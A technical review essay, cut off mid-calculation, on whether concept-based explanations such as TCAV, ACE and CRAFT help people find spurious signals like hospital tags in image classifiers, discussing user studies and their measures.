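# Do concept-based explanations help people detect flawed or biased models?

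## What is a concept-based explanation, and what counts as helping someone find a flaw?

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in terms of properties that a person can name or recognise, such as "striped", "wheel" or "ruler in the picture", and measures how much each property influences the output. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for image classifiers, where the usual alternative gives every pixel its own importance score. They are appealing partly because someone who knows what a model relies on should notice when it relies on the wrong thing, and could then stop a biased or broken model before anyone uses it. People may not notice in practice, and the studies that bear on this question have measured quite different things.

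*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical case as a motivating example. An engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays shortly before a hospital deploys it, and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's text tag in the image. The tag is a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. For their experiments, the researchers built models with this kind of defect by adding artificial signals to real knee X-rays.

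Test accuracy can hide the problem because the test images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images. Suppose the tag appears on 90% of the arthritic knees and 10% of the healthy ones, perhaps because one hospital runs a specialist clinic. A network that ignores the bone and predicts arthritis whenever it detects the tag will score 90% on such a test set. At a hospital that prints no tags, the same network will classify every knee as healthy. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern for text labels on medical images in general, with misleadingly good results while the labels are present and bad failures where the link between label and disease breaks down.

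Cropping out the tag might not be enough. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to identify which clinical centre a knee X-ray came from, with more than 95% accuracy. Patients and their outcomes differed between the centres, so a model could use the centre as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The result shows that the X-rays contain this information, but it doesn't show that any diagnostic model has used it. A press account of related work, Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, describes models that "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. When the researchers blocked one cue, the models used another.

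### Where and what

The most common tool for inspecting such a network is feature attribution, which gives each pixel or word an importance score and often displays the scores as a heatmap. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) argues that a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered. In its example, a standard image classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". A heatmap marks a region of the picture but doesn't explain the mistake. The paper's concept-based method finds two concepts, which the researchers read as "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow off a driveway, so these concepts help explain the error.

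A heatmap could work fairly well for the hospital tag, since the tag sits in one spot and a bright patch on top of it is hard to misread. But a bright patch over the knee joint could mean that the model is using bone spurs or the exposure setting of one hospital's scanner, and the heatmap would look the same in both cases. A heatmap also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about the whole class "arthritis" has to look through many heatmaps and generalise by eye.

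People can misjudge what a model relies on even when the possible features are in different parts of the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They tested each network on images without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed heatmaps to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Concept scores computed for the same networks did reflect what each network relied on. But the workers never saw those scores, so the experiment is evidence against heatmaps more than evidence that concepts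 help people.

### TCAV step by step

The concept scores came from TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper. TCAV works on a trained network without changing it.

To test for the tag, the analyst first collects a set of X-rays that carry it and a second set of random X-rays. The sets can be small (for one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine), and they need not come from the training data. The concept is defined only by these examples, so if all the tagged X-rays happen to show badly worn joints, the result will be some mixture of "tag" and "worn joint". Including tagged X-rays of healthy knees would help avoid this.

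Next she fits the concept activation vector, or CAV. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer, that is, the list of numbers which that layer passes on for each image. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The CAV, written v, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the concept's side and scaled to length one. Moving an activation along v makes it more like the activations of tagged X-rays. (*FastCAV* (2025) offers a quicker way to compute the vector, and obtained similar explanations with it.)

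Then comes a calculation for each image of the class under study, here X-rays labelled as arthritic. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and h for the function that turns those activations into the network's score for "arthritis". The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

gives the rate at which the score changes as the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. With a toy layer of two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8), an image whose gradient is (2, −1) gets 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more "tag" raises the arthritis score. An image with gradient (1, −1) gets −0.2, and a little more "tag" lowers it.

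The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative S(x) is positive. If 150 of 200 arthritic X-rays have a positive derivative, the score is 0.75. Only the sign counts, so a positive derivative adds the same amount to the score whether the tag barely affects the model's answer or determines it.

A score of 0.75 for the tag means very little on its own, and it doesn't show that the tag matters for three quarters of the patients. Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common, and the CAV of a random set can score 0.75 too. In the extreme case where everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is identical for every image, so all the derivatives have the same sign and every direction scores 0 or 1 (unless its derivative is exactly zero), however meaningless the direction is. The analyst should therefore also fit CAVs to a number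 of random image sets and compare their scores with the tag's. The tag's 0.75 is unremarkable if the random scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, but deserves attention if they all fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

Kim and colleagues published a slightly different significance test. They keep the concept's images, swap in a new batch of random counterexamples, refit the CAV and recompute the score, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value at which the concept raises the class score as often as it lowers it, and discard concepts that fail. In one layer of one network, "dotted" had received a high score for the class "zebra" but failed the test, while "striped" passed.

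A tiny influence can pass this test if it is consistent. For example, if the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is more than three standard errors above 0.5. The test also doesn't show whether the influence is legitimate, which someone who knows about knees has to decide.

### Discovered concepts and concept bottlenecks

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) saw this as its main weakness, since the possible concepts are unlimited and people may fail to pick the right ones. An engineer who has never noticed the tag will not collect a set of tagged X-rays. Their algorithm, ACE, looks for candidate concepts by cutting about 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail and grouping the segments that produce similar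 activations in the network. It then drops the outliers and computes a TCAV score for each group. Applied to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for "basketball", above the ball. The researchers then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked for that class.

CRAFT, the method behind the shovel example, also discovers concepts, but it uses matrix factorisation. Fel and colleagues feed many image crops through the network and stack the activations in a table A, with one row per crop. They then look for two smaller tables, U and W, with no negative entries, such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, represented as a direction like a CAV, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. Because no entry is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out,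 which tends to make them easier to recognise. To measure how much the concepts matter, the method scales them up and down at random and records how much the network's output varies. For the class "chain saw", the concepts looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Sparse autoencoders extend the same idea to far larger dictionaries, with thousands or even millions of entries, each a candidate concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few of these entries. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders mostly on language models.

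All three techniques leave some work for a person. *ConSim* (2025) divides a concept-based explanation into the set of concepts, their importance and their interpretation. Discovery produces the concepts but not their interpretation, so a person or another model still has to look at a cluster of small white rectangles and label it "hospital tag". The concepts so far are also all defined empirically, by examples or a fitted decomposition, and tests show how well they work. A smaller line of research instead defines concepts by theorem, for instance as Harsanyi interactions, which are the parts of a model's output that appear only when every input variable in a given set is present.

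A concept bottleneck model is built to predict a list of named concepts first and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. In one of the original examples, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research collection, to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from clinical concepts that doctors use. A user can overwrite a concept that the model got wrong and see how the grade changes. "Hospital tag" is not on such a list, but the network might still use the tag to predict "bone spurs". How closely the predicted concepts match their names depends partly on a training weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the final answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used ten clinical concepts for the same task, set this weight to 1 for knees and 0.01 for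 bird identification, and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on the choice.

### What a study can measure

There are many ways to measure whether an explanation helped the engineer. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 studies in which people used explanations of models, and sorted them by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of person and model. Only 15 of the 97 fall under detecting undesired behaviour, and at least seven of those dealt with how fair the model seemed to participants. The usual measures can be ranked from least to most informative about whether an explanation helps people catch flawed models.

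The weakest evidence that an explanation helps is that people like it. *FaCT* (2025) asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable each of 46 collections of images was as a concept. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) collected 39 responses to statements about its explanations, such as that they faithfully describe the image. It sampled only images that the models had classified correctly, so its participants never saw a model fail. Ratings like these can help a developer choose between two displays, but they are poor evidence of understanding. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to make people feel they understand a model better but have mixed effects on tested understanding, and that the two measures often disagree. In one study they cite, people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for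 Static and Evolving Data* (2026), which drew on an online survey about three explanation methods including ACE, likewise concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not the way to evaluate explanations.

Naming a concept is a harder test, because people can fail at it. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe groups of image segments in one word, and on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym of it. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 people match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe it in a word or two, then measured how similar the descriptions were. If participants all write "text" under a cluster of hospital tags, the concept is recognizable, but they haven't shown that they know how the model uses it or that the model shouldn't use it.

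Asking people to predict a model's output tests their knowledge of the model itself. Participants study some images along with the model's answers and an explanation, then guess the model's answers on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this kind of test with 1,150 people on heatmap-style methods and found that the methods' usefulness varied widely between three scenarios. *CRAFT*, by Fel and colleagues, later applied the same test to concepts. *ConSim*, which proposes an automated version, says that to its knowledge nobody had done so before, but *CRAFT* had, more than two years earlier. The test produces a utility score, which is people's accuracy after seeing explanations divided by their accuracy without them. If 72% of guesses are right with explanations and 60% without, the utility is 1.2. The highest possible score depends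 on how well people do unaided. It is 1.67 if they get 60% right and 1.25 if they get 80% right, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

Testing whether people can predict a network's answers can miss a flaw for the same reason that measuring test accuracy can. As long as the tag and the disease occur together, someone who wrongly believes that the network examines the joint will predict most of its answers correctly. Their mistake shows only on images that have one without the other, such as a healthy knee with a tag.

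Asking people which feature the model relies on is more direct. The answer "the tag" is close to what the engineer needs, but identifying the feature is not enough to recognise a flaw, which also requires a judgement about the task. The basketball network relies on jerseys, and whether that's a defect depends on what the network is used for. People can also guess when there are few options, as the 52% in the caption experiment shows.

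The strongest evidence that an explanation helps is that people reject bad models and accept good ones. Adebayo and colleagues came close to measuring this by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend deploying models that relied on a planted signal and models that did not. A study needs both kinds of model. Suppose one explanation leads people to reject 90% of flawed models and 85% of sound ones, while another leads them to reject 60% and 10%. In a study with only flawed models, the first would appear better, even though it mostly made people suspicious of every model. Even these decisions are limited evidence if the setting is artificial. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that the explanations people prefer in a simulated task may not be the ones they prefer in a realistic one.

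### Control conditions and unknown flaws

The results of any study are hard to interpret without a control condition, a group that sees no explanation or only the model's inputs and outputs. Rong and colleagues point out that a study which only compares explanation methods will always have a winner, even if none of them is useful. In the knee example, someone who looks at 30 X-rays beside the network's answers may well spot the tag without an explanation. If 55% of people do so, and 60% do so with a concept-based explanation, the explanation accounts for only five percentage points. With a control group, researchers can also detect when an explanation makes people do worse. Some studies add random explanations, which helps to separate the effect of what the explanation conveys from the effect of having something extra on the screen.

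The other requirement concerns what participants know beforehand. A flaw is known if someone has told the person inspecting the model what to look for, and unknown if not. With a known flaw, the task is to check a suspicion. TCAV suits this well, because the person can collect tagged X-rays, then compute and compare scores. With an unknown flaw, the person must first come up with the suspicion, out of everything that could be wrong with an X-ray model. Adebayo and colleagues use this difference to explain why two bodies of work seem to conflict. In one, researchers present explanations that expose a spurious signal, such as background snow that a classifier uses to recognise wolves. In the other, practitioners struggle to find such signals with explanations. Adebayo and colleagues argue that the successes often involved signals the investigators already knew of or suspected. If a study's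 instructions mention hospital tags, participants are spared the hardest part of the engineer's job, which is coming up with the suspicion. When Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV with and without such a warning, participants rejected the flawed model only when they had been warned.

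## Can people find a bias when nobody has told them what to look for?

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues provided an early argument for concepts over heatmaps, since online workers who read heatmaps did about as well as chance. In the half of the experiment that involved no people, the researchers varied how reliable the captions were across four networks. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit". They then computed TCAV scores for two kinds of concept, one built from a class's pictures and the other from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

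The TCAV scores agreed with how the networks performed on pictures without captions. All four networks recognised cabs mostly from the picture, and the picture concept scored high for that class. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when the captions were noisier, and the picture concept's score rose as well.

The half of the study with human participants used two kinds of heatmap and only the two extreme networks, one trained on perfectly reliable captions and the other on random captions. Each of the 50 workers did six tasks, for about 300 judgements. With that many guesses, chance alone would move the average by about three percentage points, so 52% correct is indistinguishable from guessing. The average hides that whenever one kind of heatmap conveyed the more important feature, the other did not, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar network can't know which kind to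 believe.

No worker saw a TCAV score, so it's unclear how they would have done with one. The questionnaire also named the picture and the caption, so workers had only two candidates to consider.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, and again chose the concepts to test, this time gender and race. They found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". They also found a link between ping-pong balls and a particular race, which other researchers had already reported. They described some of these results as confirming a suspicion. The results are evidence that TCAV can check for a known flaw.

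### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues, who include TCAV's lead author Been Kim, tested what happens when people don't already suspect a particular bias. They planted three signals in training images: a hospital tag reading "MGH" and a pattern of vertical stripes, which they counted as visible, and a blurred background, which they counted as non-visible. Besides the knee X-rays, they used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates a child's stage of bone development, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared in images from the "pre-puberty" class.

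To check whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers defined a spurious score. They started with images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to classes other than the one the signal goes with. The score is the fraction of these images that move to the signal's class when the signal is added. If the model assigns 200 untagged hand images to other classes and adding the tag moves 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They therefore knew which models were flawed, which auditors of real models usually don't. But the flawed models all relied heavily on a signal, so the results are weak evidence about models that rely on one only slightly.

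Three measures then compared the explanations, with no people involved:

- The known-signal measure tests whether the explanation of a flawed model points to the signal when the input contains it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares flawed and normal models on inputs without the signal. If the explanations look alike, someone who doesn't know about the signal has nothing to notice.
- The false-alarm measure tests whether a normal model's explanation wrongly suggests that the model uses the signal.

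The TCAV analysis of the hand X-rays used the planted signals and six clinical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. A radiologist annotated the example images, and the researchers refitted each CAV 100 times. They compared the resulting rankings using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution.

When the researchers tested for each signal explicitly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Scores on the cause-for-concern measure did not differ significantly between flawed and normal models for any of the signals, so the scores for wrists and finger joints gave no sign that a model was using a tag. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but it does mean that they would have given a user little evidence of a flaw.

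Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. This is the least secure of the three results, because their definitions don't fit their reading of the test. They define the false-alarm measure as the similarity between normal and flawed models' explanations on inputs with the signal. By that definition, finding no difference should count against TCAV, but they count it in TCAV's favour. The known-signal measure has the same problem in reverse. They may have compared different rankings from the ones the definitions describe. Their separate test of average scores also indicated that the normal models didn't rely on the signals.

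The false alarms from heatmaps are much clearer. The researchers measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 when it didn't. For dogs, the simplest method scored slightly higher on the normal model (0.76) than on the flawed one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would learn very little about whether the model was using it.

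### The user study

For the user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people. About half had trained a machine learning model before, while 52 reported no familiarity with machine learning, so the paper's term "practitioners" fits only some of them. Participants judged a dog breed classifier, not a medical model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw heatmaps, TCAV scores, a list of the training images that had most influenced an answer, or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

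The median ratings were as follows. An asterisk marks the conditions that the researchers report as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Flawed model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Control | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

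Only participants who were warned and shown TCAV explanations gave the flawed model a median rating below the midpoint. The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that only TCAV was effective with one.

The table shows slightly better results for uninformed users than this conclusion suggests. Without a warning, all three explanation groups gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the researchers mark all three differences as significant. The group that saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so this looks like general scepticism. The unwarned TCAV group gave the normal model a 4, so they seemed to find something less convincing about the flawed one. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and an engineer who feels neutral about the model may well let the hospital deploy it.

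In the table, warned TCAV users gave the normal model a median rating of 3, one point above their median for the flawed model. The gap was also one point without the warning, so the warning may have made people stricter about both models without making them better at telling the two apart. Heatmap users showed the same one-point gap in both conditions. The comparison with the control group does favour TCAV, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the normal one, with medians of 4 and 3. However, these are medians on a five-point scale, and a one-point difference can reflect a large or small shift in opinion.

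The results of the statistical tests would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't give them. It describes an analysis of variance, a follow-up test for pairs of conditions, and comparisons of each explanation with the control condition. The appendix it cites for the statistics contains tables of participants' gender and experience and box plots of the ratings, but no p-values, test statistics or effect sizes. Participants also had to give a reason for each rating, but the paper doesn't analyse those reasons, so we don't know how many of the people who rejected the flawed model had correctly identified the planted signal.

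The unwarned result is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether the TCAV chart those participants saw had a bar for the planted signal. If it did, they mostly didn't act on evidence that was in front of them, which suggests that people need help recognising a bad concept. But if the chart had no such bar, they had almost no chance of finding the bias, and people in that position need a method that puts the concept on the chart.

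Later work on concepts cites the study, including *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) and *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (2023). The median of 2 among warned TCAV users and the less secure finding about false alarms could both be used to support concept-based explanations. But the first concerns a known flaw, and neither shows that TCAV helps people find an unknown one.

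### Why TCAV stays silent

Adebayo and colleagues trace the failure to TCAV's dependence on concepts that the user supplies. A chart of six clinical concepts shows results only for the six that someone chose to test, though it can look like a complete list of what the model uses.

The scores for the bones may not reveal the bias even indirectly, because they don't necessarily drop when a model relies on the tag. Suppose a sound model computes its arthritis score as 2 × bone damage, and a flawed one as 0.1 × bone damage + 3 × tag. More bone damage raises the arthritis score in both models, for every image. TCAV counts only the sign of the effect, so "bone damage" gets the maximum score of 1 in both (assuming that the directions for bone damage and tag are at right angles), although its effect in the flawed model is one-twentieth as large. A measure that took the size of the effect into account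 would do better here, but the user would still have to work out what the flawed model was using instead of the bone.

One remedy is to test many concepts, including ones nobody suspects. *Discover and Cure* (2023) builds a large bank of possible spurious concepts, uses an image generator to produce example pictures from their names, and fits a CAV for each. The user no longer has to suspect the right concept, but someone still has to include its name in the bank. Most people would include "snow" or "grass", but probably not the tag of one particular hospital.

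Discovery methods such as ACE don't need a list of concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether ACE's segmentation step would separate their planted signals from the rest of the image. It failed for stripes and blur, and it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples. They take this as a sign that ACE might miss hidden signals, which seems a bit pessimistic for the tag. ACE normally uses about 50 images, so a quarter of them would still give about a dozen tags, which might be enough to form a group. Because they tested only the segmentation, we don't know whether ACE would find the tag. It seems unlikely to find the blur, which has no outline to segment along.

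*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the study more directly. It proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and finds that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on such signals but that people often can't perceive it. If that's right, software might be able to extract this information and report the suspected reliance to a person.

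### Candidates without bias labels

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, propose a method of this kind. The auditor needs a finished model and images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the bias. The method first discovers concepts for each class by matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, then uses the model's mistakes to work out which are suspicious.

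If the model misses a case of arthritis, the damage to the bone should still be there, so the tag is more likely what was missing. If the model diagnoses arthritis in a healthy knee, there is no damage to see, so a tag may well have caused the error. A spurious concept should therefore tend to be absent when the model misses a case and present when it raises a false alarm.

Presence alone turned out to be a noisy guide, so Vitry and colleagues ask what the model would need to change. For each mistake, they compute the direction in which the layer's activations would have to move to make the answer less wrong, take one step in that direction, and leave the model's weights alone. Then they compare the active concepts before and after the step. The bias score of a concept is

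S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

where E_FN is the net share of missed cases in which the step switches the concept on, and E_FP is the net share of false alarms in which the step switches it off.

For example, if the model misses 100 arthritic knees, and the tag concept is active in 10 of them before the step and 80 after it, E_FN is 0.7. If the model also raises 50 false alarms, and the concept is active in 45 of them before the step and 15 after, E_FP is 0.6. The tag's bias score is then 0.65, and Vitry and colleagues flag any concept above 0.55. A legitimate concept such as "bone spurs" should change less, and might score 0.1.

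The reasoning assumes that the model makes its mistakes because of a shortcut, which may not hold for mild arthritis. If the model misses arthritis in a knee because the bone spurs are faint, the step may well switch "bone spurs" on and make a valid concept look suspicious.

The researchers tested the method on three standard datasets with known biases, setting each bias's correlation with the label to 95% in training. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the digit. Waterbirds shows waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The model has to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious signal.

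The method worked well on Waterbirds. Concepts with a bias score above 0.55 consisted mostly of background, and their activity correlated with the true background label at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. Removing the flagged concepts from the activations while the model was running raised accuracy on the worst-performing group (such as waterbirds on land) from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

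The results on CelebA were less clear. Removing the flagged concepts raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 43.4% to 53.8%, but those concepts had a correlation with gender of only 0.16, barely above the 0.12 for other concepts. Vitry and colleagues suggest that signs of gender are spread over the whole face, so small patches capture only associated features such as hair length or eye make-up. A patch-based method might miss a background blur for a similar reason, though they didn't test one.

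On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts correlated with colour, but removing them often made the model worse. Accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 31.2% to 15.0% when the audit images had no link between colour and digit. The researchers think colour and shape were too entangled to remove separately. The method did not flag a concept for the digit nine, whose planted colour was grey, in any run.

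The method also raises false alarms. At the 0.55 threshold Vitry and colleagues use, it flagged an average of between one and two concepts per digit model trained without colour bias, compared with roughly three to six per biased model. They conclude that the method doesn't find bias where there is none, but they base this on no concept in the unbiased models scoring above 0.7. An auditor who treated every flag as a defect would reject sound models. If a person reviews the flags as a shortlist, one or two false leads take fairly little effort to check.

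How much this method would help the engineer with the knee X-rays depends on her test images. If the tag appears on 90% of arthritic knees and 10% of healthy ones, a model that relies on the tag misclassifies exactly the tagged healthy knees and the untagged arthritic ones, and the method can analyse those errors. If every arthritic knee has a tag and no healthy one does, the same model makes no mistakes, so the method has nothing to analyse. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough errors and suggest using deliberately difficult test images when there are few. The engineer would have to obtain those images without knowing what should make them difficult, perhaps by getting X-rays from another hospital.

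Other recent methods look for candidates elsewhere. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) starts from the images on which a biased classifier is most confident, on the theory that a shortcut is more likely to dominate those. *S²COPE* (2026) generates concepts in words. Applied to 29,967 images of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without being given the names of any artefacts. Filtering out images with these concepts and retraining the final classifier reduced how often adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error, from 74.9% to 59.9%. But the researchers used labels for the patches to choose which groups of concepts to filter out, so nobody had to read a list of concepts and realise that "orange circular marker"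 shouldn't be on it.

In Salient ImageNet, which *Diffexplainer* (2024) describes as a predecessor, human reviewers decided whether each visual feature was a core part of the object or spurious. *Diffexplainer* reports a user study in which realistic example images worked better for this task than heatmaps of features. But people asked to sort features this way already know that some may be spurious, so they are more like the warned participants than the unwarned ones.

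The tests by Vitry and colleagues had no human participants. The researchers used an image classifier to label the flagged concepts, partly to avoid the biases of manual inspection. For landbirds, the labels included "bamboo", which would probably make an auditor suspicious. For the class "blond", they were "human hair", "hair" and "body hair". The researchers, who knew that the bias was gender, looked at the patches and concluded that the concept captured the length and shape of the hair more than its colour. An auditor who didn't know about the bias might see "hair" listed under "blond" and move on.

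## Do discovered concepts show people more than the model's outputs do?

With discovery methods, people don't have to guess which concepts to test, but someone still has to look at the resulting groups of image patches and work out how the model uses them. It takes less work to look at many images beside the model's answers and search for a pattern. This is roughly how Twitter users found out that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour.

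Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) give that example in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* and compare the two approaches in an experiment. People who saw discovered concepts did far worse than people who saw only images sorted by the model's output. Two other teams found that discovered concepts helped people a lot. The three studies differ in many ways, so it is not obvious which differences explain the conflicting results.

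### Animals made of blocks

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs sits further inwards on a Peeky and further outwards on a Stretchy, with a narrow range in between where the position of the legs doesn't determine which animal it is. The researchers could also vary the animal's colour, its posture, the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres) and the background colour.

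The researchers biased two of these attributes, colour and block shape. In ambiguous cases, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help a model classify them. Clear Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies round ones, but shape was unrelated to the class in ambiguous cases. Background and posture were unrelated to the class throughout.

A model doesn't necessarily pick up every bias in its training data, so the researchers tested what their network had learned by changing one attribute at a time and recording how often its answer flipped. Changing the legs' position flipped 41.7% of answers, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. They also checked whether each attribute moved the score in a consistent direction. The change in colour explained 75% of the variance in how the score changed, shape 31%, and background less than 1%.

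This gave them an answer key in which legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are not. Posture is the least certain entry. Bending the animal flipped 3.6% of answers, almost as many as changing the block shape, but unlike changing the shape, it moved the score unpredictably in either direction. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong according to the key, but the mistake was understandable.

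The main study had 240 participants, all recruited online. Each watched three tutorial videos and then saw one of three displays, each with 50 images:

- The sorted grid arranged images in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. This was the control condition.
- The counterfactual display showed, in each row, one animal that the researchers had redrawn step by step so that the network's answer moved from one class to the other.
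- The concept display showed, in each row, five images that shared a discovered concept, with the matching regions highlighted.

Participants then judged each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and wrote a sentence to justify each answer. The researchers dropped 48 people for copying and pasting answers or seriously misunderstanding the task, including 21 from the concept group and only 9 from the control group. This left 192 people. Removing confused people should have raised the concept group's score, if it changed the score at all.

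The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

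Guessing would score 50%, answering "relevant" every time would score 60%, and answering "irrelevant" every time would score 40%. The concept group scored below all three, so the concepts misled people. About 81% of the group believed the background mattered, and a slight majority believed the legs did not, although the legs mattered far more than anything else.

Participants' written reasons help explain these mistakes. They often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, a problem the researchers counted 38 times. One participant, who had expected to see only the legs and the ends of the spine highlighted, rejected the legs' position because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Another noticed rows that highlighted the animal but not the background, and concluded that the reason could be "color, shape or rotation". These are reasonable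 ways to read a highlighted region, but they led people to wrong answers or no answer.

The sorted grid also had limited success. Its high average comes mostly from attributes that are easy to judge. In the control group, 59% answered correctly on colour, the subtle bias that an auditor would most want to find. In a preliminary study of 43 people using the same kind of grid, 49% got colour right. Many participants expected every image to fit the rule, so they dismissed colour after seeing a single blue Stretchy.

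Counterfactuals raised the figure for colour to 82% but also caused some new mistakes. The background shifted very slightly in the redrawn images, and 12 participants took this as a sign that the background mattered. Overall, the counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the control group. Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons of single attributes before collecting the data, so the result for colour is weaker evidence than the overall scores.

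### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The most favourable evidence for discovered concepts comes from the prediction test that Colin and colleagues designed. In each of three sessions, participants study five images, then predict the model's answers for seven new ones without seeing explanations for them. One control group never gets an explanation, and another gets a map of visually striking regions that is unrelated to the model.

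The benchmark has three scenarios. In one, a biased classifier separates huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a classifier separates two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by their outline. In the third, a standard image classifier often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half the images shown are ones the model got wrong, so participants who just name the animal will predict the model's output badly.

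Fel and colleagues ran the test with CRAFT, their own discovery method. For huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT explanations predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the model's answers in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. People without explanations managed 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. The utility score is the ratio of the two:

94.5 / 61.6 ≈ 1.53

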